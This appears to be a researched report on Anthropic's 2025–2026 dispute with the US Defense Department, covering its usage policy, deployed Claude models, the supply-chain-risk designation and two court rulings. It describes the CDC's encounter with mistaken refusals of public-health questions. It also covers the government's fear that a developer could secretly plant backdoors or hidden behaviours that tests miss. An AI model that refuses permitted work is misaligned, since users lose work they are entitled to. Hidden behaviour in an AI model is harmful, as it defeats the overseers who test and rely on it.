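Anthropic's usage policy for military work is separate from the one ordinary customers accept. Anthropic calls it a government-specific addendum, and the companies that provided Claude to the Defense Department through their platforms agreed to it. The policy became more permissive over time, or at least more explicit. In 2024, Anthropic's exceptions for selected agencies allowed foreign intelligence analysis but kept a ban on malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, the department's version permitted offensive cyber operations and "certain intelligence collection". Anthropic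 may not regard a lawful military cyberattack as "malicious", so the change may be smaller than it looks.

Throughout this period, the policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans are narrow. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy". On that definition, Claude could suggest a target as long as a person decided whether to attack it. The surveillance ban covers only mass surveillance of Americans, so it doesn't restrict foreign intelligence or smaller-scale surveillance of Americans.

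Anthropic justified the bans partly by the limits of its product. Its complaint said that it had never tested Claude for either use and was not confident that the model would work reliably in lethal autonomous warfare. This argument is more technical than the public quarrel suggested. A manufacturer that tells a customer not to use a machine beyond its tested limits isn't usually claiming authority over the customer's work. The surveillance ban is harder to defend on these grounds, because Anthropic's main objection was that Claude might be too effective at surveillance.

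Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing either ban, so it could only claim breach of contract or decline to supply the next model. It would have to learn of a violation before doing either. The district court found that Anthropic lacks "direct visibility" into the department's use, though it could still hear about that use indirectly from contractors or officials.

A source told Axios in February 2026 that Anthropic was confident the military had complied with the company's usage policy in every case. A spokesperson added that Anthropic worked closely with partners to ensure compliance. The claim of full compliance is difficult to assess because Anthropic cannot read the prompts or the risk scores. It can base its confidence only on what its partners tell it or on the absence of complaints, and neither would reveal a violation that the people involved wanted to hide.

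### Why Anthropic cannot change or switch off a deployed model

Using a language model does not change its weights, the stored numbers from which the computer calculates every answer. This is why the district court described deployed Claude models as static, meaning that they cannot "degrade or change" on their own, however many prompts the military sends.

Changing the model or switching it off from outside would require access to the computers that run it. On its commercial service, Anthropic can add a filter or replace one version with another. On the Defense Department's systems, Anthropic's role ends when it provides the model to the department or a main contractor. After that, it can only train a new model, and the department decides whether and when to install it.

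The department's original case for the blacklisting gave a different account. In a memo of March 2, 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. On March 17 he told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the military's access. In his next declaration, a week later, he omitted that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates.

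Before anyone uses a new version in operations, the cloud companies and the department run security tests and evaluate the model independently. Evaluators give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not carry out or supervise this work, and only responds to the department's feedback and requests. On government testing, this is roughly what the retired general Jack Shanahan had asked for in 2025. It also suggests that critics who doubted that the department was testing new models may have been too pessimistic about Claude, though the court's findings describe the procedure and not how demanding the tests were.

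The remaining worry concerns the period before delivery, when Anthropic has complete control of training. The government argued that the company could secretly change a future model to reflect its own moral judgments. The district court noted that the department had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such a change. In September, the appeals court in Washington took the worry more seriously in a separate case, where the majority held that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

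Testing reduces this risk but cannot eliminate it, because evaluators see only how a model responds to the prompts they try and could miss a hidden behaviour that appears in rare circumstances. This is true of any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than other "black box" models. But it believed that Anthropic, unlike other suppliers, could not be trusted.

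The static copy also has a safety drawback that received much less attention in court. Its isolation prevents Anthropic from fixing problems as well as from interfering with operations. If researchers discovered a new way to trick Claude into dangerous behaviour, Anthropic might quickly protect commercial users with an extra classifier. But the classified copy would keep the weakness until Anthropic had trained a replacement and the department had tested and installed it, unless the department or its contractors added their own protection.

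### The CDC incident

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, encountered refusals in 2025. Government lawyers later cited these refusals repeatedly in the case against Anthropic as a reason for distrust.

The district court found little to support that reading. Nothing in the record indicated that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously, or even carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the fix. Anthropic said it had acted promptly, but a message from the contract talks the following winter described the issue as only "almost resolved", so the fix may have been slower than Anthropic suggested.

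The court did not describe the refused prompts. A likely explanation is that the agency's questions about dangerous diseases resembled those of someone trying to cause an outbreak. AI companies have good reason to make a public model cautious about such questions, since it often can't identify the user, but a public-health agency also has good reason to ask them. The tool didn't work for the people using it, though both sides may have acted sensibly.

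The best argument for a version like Claude Gov is that when the company knows which institution is using the model, it can relax a safeguard for that institution without relaxing it for everyone else. The alternative, loosening the public model until it satisfies every legitimate government user, would be worse for safety.

But the incident doesn't justify every difference between Claude Gov and the commercial model. The CDC needed fewer mistaken refusals, and a lab could in principle offer a more permissive model while still being able to see prompts and intervene. Anthropic lost both abilities because of where and how the military runs Claude. OpenAI later described a design in which it would keep control of some safeguards.

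### The question about a military operation

By February 2026, Claude's military uses included intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, according to Amodei. He did not name specific operations. Public information about individual operations comes mainly from anonymous sources, and reports usually refer to "Claude" without specifying the version. The model was probably Claude Gov, since the Defense Department had that version for national-security work.

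U.S. special operations forces raided Venezuela on January 3, 2026 and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. According to Scientific American, the Wall Street Journal reported that the forces used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two sources who said the military used Claude during the active operation, not just in preparation for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did or whether Palantir was involved. The military had previously used the model to analyse satellite images or intelligence, so it may have done something similar here. No Americans died in the raid, but Cuba and Venezuela said dozens of their soldiers and security personnel died.

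A senior administration official claimed in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that, after the raid, an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether it had involved Claude. The official said the question implied disapproval, "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot". The Palantir executive also took it as disapproval, according to a report in The Hill that Fortune (2026) cited. Anthropic denied the official's account, saying it had not discussed specific operations with the department and that its conversations with partners had not gone beyond "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

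The court record is more reliable than the press reports but establishes less. Michael stated in a declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive had commented to a company that supplied the department with operational support software. The district court could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance, the legality or morality of the use, or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use. Amodei told the department, before it blacklisted Anthropic, that the company did not object to what the military had done with its tools.

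The court named neither Venezuela nor Palantir. The operation was probably the Maduro raid, because the press reports also describe an Anthropic executive questioning a military contractor about an active operation. But that link comes from the press reports, not the court's findings.

Even if the official's version is accurate, Anthropic could not see its model's prompts, so it had no way to learn whether the military had used the model in a raid except by asking the contractor. The department then treated the executive's question as a reason to distrust Anthropic, and Michael included it in his memo recommending the blacklisting. A supplier that saw this might well decide not to ask next time, and would then know even less about whether customers were following its policy.

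The department's concern was understandable, since commanders need to know that a tool will keep working and may not want a supplier questioning an operation while troops are in danger. But Anthropic could not have withdrawn the deployed copy even if it had objected. The more realistic danger was that Anthropic would become reluctant to supply future models out of disapproval. That is a reason to look for a second supplier, but a much weaker reason to suspect sabotage.

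### Reported use in Iran

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that U.S. Central Command, the military headquarters responsible for the Middle East, had used Anthropic's model in the American bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". The Intercept, citing the report, noted that this was after Hegseth had banned the company. However, his order allowed the department to keep using Claude for up to six months while it found a replacement.

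"Target identification" could mean that Claude summarised intelligence reports that mentioned a building, or that it produced a ranked list of places to bomb. The risk of a deadly mistake depends on which it was and how carefully people checked the results. The phrase alone doesn't show that the military broke Anthropic's rules, since the ban on lethal autonomous warfare allowed Claude to support attacks that people decided on. But the policy also contained other restrictions whose full text is not public, so outsiders can't be certain that targeting work complied with all of them.

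Amodei said he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the strike on Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. A chief executive in his position has an obvious interest in not knowing, but his answer is consistent with the court's finding that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts. He also went further than the company had on Venezuela by admitting a gap in its knowledge, whereas a spokesperson had declined to comment on whether Claude had been part of any specific operation.

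His answer leaves open whether Claude was involved in the strike. If the model did contribute to a mistake, correcting the fault in a later version would require Anthropic to know what the operators had asked, what Claude had answered and whether anyone had checked the answer. Only the military or its contractors could provide those details.

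## Anthropic's refusal of the "all lawful uses" clause

For more than a year, the Defense Department used Claude under Anthropic's restrictions without treating them as a security risk. In fall 2025, the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, and the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction. It wanted a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government did not dispute this account before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

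### The talks over GenAI.mil

The department launched GenAI.mil for its 3 million staff in December 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Federal Times' *Hegseth and Anthropic CEO set to meet as debate intensifies* noted that OpenAI joined the platform in early February 2026 for unclassified tasks. Claude was already on classified networks but not on GenAI.mil, so the dispute affected the terms of Anthropic's existing work as well as new work. Some news reports confused GenAI.mil with classified work. DW, for example, described Hegseth's later ultimatum as a demand that Anthropic open its technology for use in a "classified setting", as its rivals had. PBS News' *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech* matched the court record more closely when it called Anthropic the last of its peers not to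 supply a new internal military network.

From December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026, Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. They also met in early December. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that at the meeting Michael asked whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic's spokesman called this "patently false" and said every draft the company had proposed allowed missile defence.

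Michael later told the court that, at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call "in real time" for an exception to a red line. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policy. Both accounts could be partly true. Anthropic may have offered an exception for missile defence and suggested phone calls for cases nobody had foreseen, and Michael could reasonably have found that suggestion alarming.

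### The memorandum of January 9

Hegseth then made the demand a rule for every supplier. His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) explained that, in practice, a use of AI would only have to meet the legal standard that applies to military force in general.

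The clause was part of a plan to adopt AI much faster. Hegseth wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for future purchases. He ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" in security approvals, testing and certification, and created a board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what people intend.

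Removing blockers in testing could mean quicker or fewer tests. Either way, the department would have less time to find out for itself what a new model does badly, so a supplier's warnings would become more valuable. Under the same memorandum, the department was to reject suppliers' restrictions, including any based on such a warning.

### Does "lawful" settle what is safe?

On January 15 Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the guardrails Anthropic wanted. He said they were based on the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's operations.

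Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was about reliability. Amodei accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but said that today's models were not reliable enough to run them and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to improve reliability, and that the department had not accepted. The argument is strong because a developer may have seen its model fail in ways the customer has not, and if no person approves an attack, nobody can catch such an error before it kills someone.

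The surveillance argument was mostly about the law. Amodei wrote that, to the extent that mass surveillance of Americans was legal, this was only because the law had "not yet caught up" with AI. Agencies can buy records without a warrant, and a model can automatically turn them into a profile of each person, which used to require a great many analysts. Anthropic also had a technical concern that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

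The Pentagon's spokesman agreed that the two uses would be unlawful, according to Lawfare's *The Pentagon Goes to War With Anthropic* (2026). If he was right, the two bans would not have stopped the department from doing anything lawful. But the purchased records show that at least some mass surveillance is legal, so his assurance offered less protection than it seemed to.

The limits on autonomous weapons can also change, because the department's main rules on them are in its own Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the defense secretary to update that directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. An update could tighten or loosen the rules, and a company that agrees to "all lawful uses" accepts whatever they become. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the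 University of Minnesota, said on Lawfare's podcast that a supplier may feel protected by a department guideline that the department is free to rewrite.

An "all lawful uses" clause does not ensure that every use it permits is safe. The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and using a hopelessly unreliable weapon would violate it. But someone has to know that the weapon is unreliable, and the clause provides no way to find that out.

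The department decides whether every other weapon is fit for use, and it could still reasonably insist on doing the same for AI. A permanent ban is also a blunt way to convey that a model is not yet ready, because it stays in force when the model improves. The two sides could have agreed that the ban would lapse once a model passed certain tests, which would have used Anthropic's knowledge without giving it the final word. That solution would not work for surveillance, because Anthropic wanted a limit that Congress had never enacted, and better technology would make its concern more serious.

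### The case against a supplier's veto

In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) put the department's principle better than its own officials did: nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then decide which missions it could fly. He also asked readers who sympathised with Anthropic to imagine xAI refusing to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement under a future president. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and the next company's ethics may be worse.

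The department's practical argument was about time. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." A commander under missile attack can't stop to call Anthropic, and even with a written exception, someone still has to decide whether it applies.

Michael also worried about the department's dependence on Anthropic. After the raid on Venezuela and Anthropic's reported question to Palantir, he feared that a guardrail or a refusal could stop the software in "the next fight like this one". Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reported that when Michael took this concern to Hegseth, the department's leaders realised how much they relied on a single supplier. The appeals court in Washington later expressed the same fear more forcefully, writing of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail,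 as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

However, a usage policy can't shut a model down. Anthropic had no control over deployed copies, so Claude would have kept working for a commander who ignored the ban. A refusal trained into the model could leave a commander without its help in the middle of a fight, but deleting two lines from a contract to allow "all lawful uses" would not retrain the model. Some observers thought the department wanted compliance from the model as well as permission to use it. The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* described the threat of compulsion as an attempt to make Anthropic train a Claude that would obey military orders.

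The ban did give Anthropic some power. Contractors bound by the usage policy would have had reason to object to a breach, and Anthropic could have withheld its next model from a department that wanted every new model within 30 days. But any company whose contract is up for renewal has that leverage over future supply. Customers usually guard against it by having a second supplier, and Michael told the *All-In* podcast that he wanted all the labs on the same terms because "I need redundancy".

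If the ban was too weak to be a veto, it was also weak protection for Americans, because the government could buy unrestricted AI from someone else, as Rozenshtein pointed out. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Federal Times that Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to accept all lawful applications. Rozenshtein concluded that Congress should write the rules, because only legislation would survive a change of supplier or president. In the meantime, he thought, Anthropic could keep its red lines and the Pentagon could find another vendor. Amodei repeatedly told the Pentagon that Anthropic would help it move to another supplier.

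### The ultimatum and the refusal

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He brought his deputy, two under secretaries, his chief spokesman and the department's general counsel, according to *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. The best account of what he said comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, because the government did not dispute it in court. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He did not say that Anthropic's models were unsafe or compromised.

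Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the department might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, whose reach is uncertain. Reports that week disagreed about the threat. One person told Michigan Public (2026) that Hegseth had raised the possibility of cancelling the $200 million contract, while an official told Albergotti that the department would both compel Anthropic and label it a risk.

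Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. They are easier to reconcile if the department worried about depending on Anthropic, since an unreliable supplier can still be hard to replace. Michael also said publicly that a rogue developer could "poison the model", but the threats don't fit a fear of sabotage. A department that seriously expected this from Anthropic would hardly force the company to build more models for it.

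On February 26 Amodei refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it may choose its contractors. McIntyre reports in *Anthropic digs in on maintaining guardrails* that Michael responded on X by calling Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex". Michael added that the department would not let any big technology company "decide Americans' civil liberties". The complaint was odd because Anthropic was asking for less surveillance, but Michael was making the same democratic argument that Rozenshtein had made.

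### The directives and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth said he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on unrelated work. In the same announcement, he ordered Anthropic to keep working for the department, declaring that it "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months, which Amodei had already offered to do.

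Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) replied the same day that the company supported all lawful national-security uses except the two it had excluded. It said that, to the best of the company's knowledge, these exceptions had not affected "a single government mission". This was weak evidence because Anthropic could not see the missions, but Michael did not name any mission that the restrictions had blocked when he argued for the blacklisting.

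The formal justification came after the announcement. In a four-page memo finished on March 2, Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He also objected to the company's public statements. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. He made a second determination that day under a separate procurement law, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) recounts. Two courts later disagreed about whether Hegseth had acted legally.

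The letter Anthropic received on March 4 was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded the company from contracts involving national security systems but did not repeat the post's ban on all business with military contractors.

On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. Two days earlier, he had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in a memo. He may have seen the designation as a way to press for a deal, which would mean he didn't believe his own memo. More charitably, he may have thought that acceptable terms would remove much of the danger, but the government later told the court that it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of" its contractual rights.

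The email doesn't show which side had changed its position. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published the next day, describes the talks as "productive conversations" about work that would respect both exceptions. Amodei also apologised for the tone of an internal post, written on February 27 and leaked on March 4, in which he had accused the department and OpenAI of lying about their new agreement. The leak can't have helped the talks, but the district court's order doesn't show that it ended them. No agreement followed, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

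### The effect on civilian agencies and contractors

Civilian agencies began to comply within hours of the president's post. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. An internal State Department message told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended the government version of Claude, and the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons paused work that used Claude.

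The supply chain designation covered only national security systems, so it did not require civilian agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Even so, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates mortgage companies, announced that the agency was ending all use of them. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services told employees on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so the department had apparently decided to disable Claude before it knew what relied on it.

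One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Anthropic told the court that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Anthropic made these forecasts while seeking the court's protection, but the government's case did not depend on the damage being small.

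On March 26 the district court blocked the president's order, Hegseth's directive and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued, so the civilian ban was in full force for about four weeks. In April, news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were beginning to deploy Anthropic's new model, Mythos. NASA had previously cut off at least some access to the company's services.

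## Two court rulings on the exclusion of Anthropic

Hegseth had excluded Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged both exclusions in court on March 9, 2026. It won one case in San Francisco in August and lost the other in Washington in September. The courts considered largely the same events but disagreed about why the department had acted and whether it had the power to do so.

### Two laws, two definitions

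Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a global computer industry had left military systems open to attack. Section 4713 of Title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both let an official exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk", but they define the term differently. The table compares the definitions quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and, for the newer law, by the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

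| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation |
| What is at risk | National security systems | Certain information technology products and the information on them |
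| To what end | To spy, or to deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system's use | To spy, or to deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product's use |
| Where a supplier can challenge an exclusion | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Anthropic had to bring two cases because of the difference in the last row. A supplier has 60 days from notice of a Section 4713 exclusion to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The 2018 act bars every other court from reviewing the exclusion. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in a district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for suing federal agencies. It also had to use the district court to challenge the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company, because neither was an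 action under the 2018 act.

Both laws require the official to find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

### Opposite results in the spring

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the president's order, Hegseth's directive and the Section 3252 designation. The injunction did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay.

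The Section 4713 exclusion remained in force because Lin had no power over it, and on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it. In the order, published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the judges called the questions in the case "novel and difficult", so their refusal gave little indication of who would eventually win.

The judges based their decision mainly on the balance of harms. According to the government technology news site MeriTalk, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the department obtained vital AI during a war. Contractors therefore still could not use Claude on defence contracts, despite Lin's injunction. The judges did agree to hear the case quickly, with oral argument on May 19.

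### Judge Lin's ruling of August 27

Lin decided the case without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts. She first held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech substantially motivated that response. The government can still win by proving it would have done the same without the speech.

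The government's motive was hard to establish because Anthropic was saying much the same thing in public as in the negotiations. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without making any public statements.

Lin rejected this partly because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without the department recording any supply chain concern. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute had reached the press. She also noted that the government said it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights, so Anthropic could not have removed the fear by signing. Her first reason is more convincing, since the department could answer the second by saying that Anthropic's refusal had caused its distrust. But Under Secretary Michael's memo for the department helped Anthropic, because it listed the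 company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

Courts give the government more leeway to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or customer. Lin held that this leeway did not apply, because an ordinary customer does not bar other companies from doing business with a supplier it has dropped. She added that Anthropic would win even if the leeway did apply. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether cancelling a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

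Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The Fifth Amendment generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government both damages its reputation and takes away a legal right. The government had branded Anthropic an adversary and ended its right to compete for federal work, but Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. The government may act first in an emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group could move its money, but Lin found no emergency here. Secrecy was not an obstacle to giving notice either, since the government later filed its entire record on the public docket.

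Advance notice might have made a difference, because Michael's assessment relied on a mistake about the technology. His memo warned of "hidden biases or backdoors". Lin found nothing in the government's record explaining, even in general terms, how Anthropic could access a model after delivery. By the summer, the government had told her that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". The department had also set up an audit to look for malicious intrusions in the Anthropic technology it already had, and did not claim to have found any. It still feared tampering before delivery, but Lin did not consider that urgent, because the department decides when to install a new model.

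Michael had argued that Anthropic's restrictive terms met the statutory definition of a supply chain risk because they amounted to "an operational veto". Lin disagreed, holding that Section 3252 concerns covert acts, "not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The department's own 2012 instructions had described the threat as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Unlike a saboteur, a company that openly insists on a restriction gives its customer the chance to choose another supplier.

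Lin also found procedural failures. Hegseth had declared that no milder measure would work, but there was no evidence that anyone had considered one, and his letters to six congressional committees left out the discussion that the law requires. The department's rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael, who held a different post, wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. A more careful department could avoid these mistakes next time, but following the procedures would not make an open disagreement sabotage.

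The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic, although its lawyer had refused in March to agree to an injunction against the ban.

Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points. She rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude. She also found that several agencies, including NASA, had not taken a final decision that Anthropic could challenge under one of the laws it cited. Her ruling left the department free to choose another vendor and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

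### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the department in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. President Trump appointed both judges, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) noted after the May hearing.

The D.C. Circuit majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk under Section 4713. As evidence, it said that Anthropic has disabled Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and trains it to follow a written "constitution" of general principles. Such restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also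 left the department unsure that Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

These facts fit Section 4713, the newer law, more easily than Section 3252. Under Section 4713 the risk can come from "any person", and it includes manipulating a product's design to deny someone its use. A developer that trains a model to refuse a customer's task arguably does this, even with good intentions. A contract restriction can't by itself stop the model from doing a task, but the department can see from it which tasks Anthropic wants to prevent, and could fear that Anthropic would train the next model to refuse them.

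At the hearing, Katsas suggested setting aside the "crazy rhetoric" and the worry about a kill switch, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He said the department would still have a concern because "the model is unpredictable." Axios pointed out that other companies' models are opaque too. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines."

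"Ample" seems too strong a word for this evidence. The best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial Claude, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the overseas operation. But the majority was reviewing a prediction about security, and courts usually defer to the government on those. A few incidents can be enough to make such a prediction reasonable. The majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

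The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. On speech, it held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. That contrast leaves out Anthropic's public criticism of the department's position during the negotiations, which was the speech at the centre of Lin's ruling. A company can lose a contract over its terms and also be punished further for criticising the department in public.

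On due process, the D.C. Circuit found that the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to respond. The 2018 act lets an agency delay notice when national security is urgently at stake. By June 4 Anthropic had received the department's decision on reconsidering the exclusion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court later combined a second petition, No. 26-1162, with the first.

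This part of the ruling is hard to reconcile with a decision the same appeals court had issued in August, which Lin cited repeatedly. The court held in that case that the department should have given a company called Hesai notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a "Chinese military company". The 2018 act's provision for urgent cases may explain the difference, but Lin had found no urgency in the department's treatment of Anthropic.

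### The dissent and the argument over "manipulate"

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by President George H. W. Bush, dissented. Bloomberg Government reported that she had spoken of a "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing. The remark suggests that she thought the department had exceeded its powers, though a comment during argument is weaker evidence of a judge's reasoning than a written opinion.

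In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. He argued that Congress's own words support a different reading of which threats the law was meant to address.

The majority has a good textual argument about who can pose a risk. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law used "an adversary", so it probably meant to cover more than enemies. But that wording doesn't establish what conduct counts as a risk. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific examples before it. Read that way, the phrase would cover a hidden change to a model but not a refusal that the developer has described publicly and the customer can test for. This reading seems better, because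 otherwise a safety feature that works as advertised could count as tampering.

### How both rulings can stand

The rulings concern different government actions, so agencies can obey both. Lin's judgment covers the Section 3252 designation, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit upheld only the Section 4713 exclusion. Because the two sections define risk differently, Anthropic can be a risk under Section 4713 without being an "adversary" under Section 3252.

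The courts' conclusions about motive are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day. The reasons before the D.C. Circuit came largely from a memo by Michael, an under secretary, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and his memo was also the basis for the designation that Lin set aside. Lin concluded that the government was punishing speech, the D.C. Circuit concluded that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, and neither court has to follow the other.

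| Customer | Position after the two rulings |
|---|---|
| Defense Department | Excludes Claude from its systems |
| Military contractors, for their Defense Department work | May not use Claude |
| Military contractors, for unrelated work | May use Claude |
| Civilian agencies | May buy Claude but do not have to |
| Private customers without military work | May use Claude |

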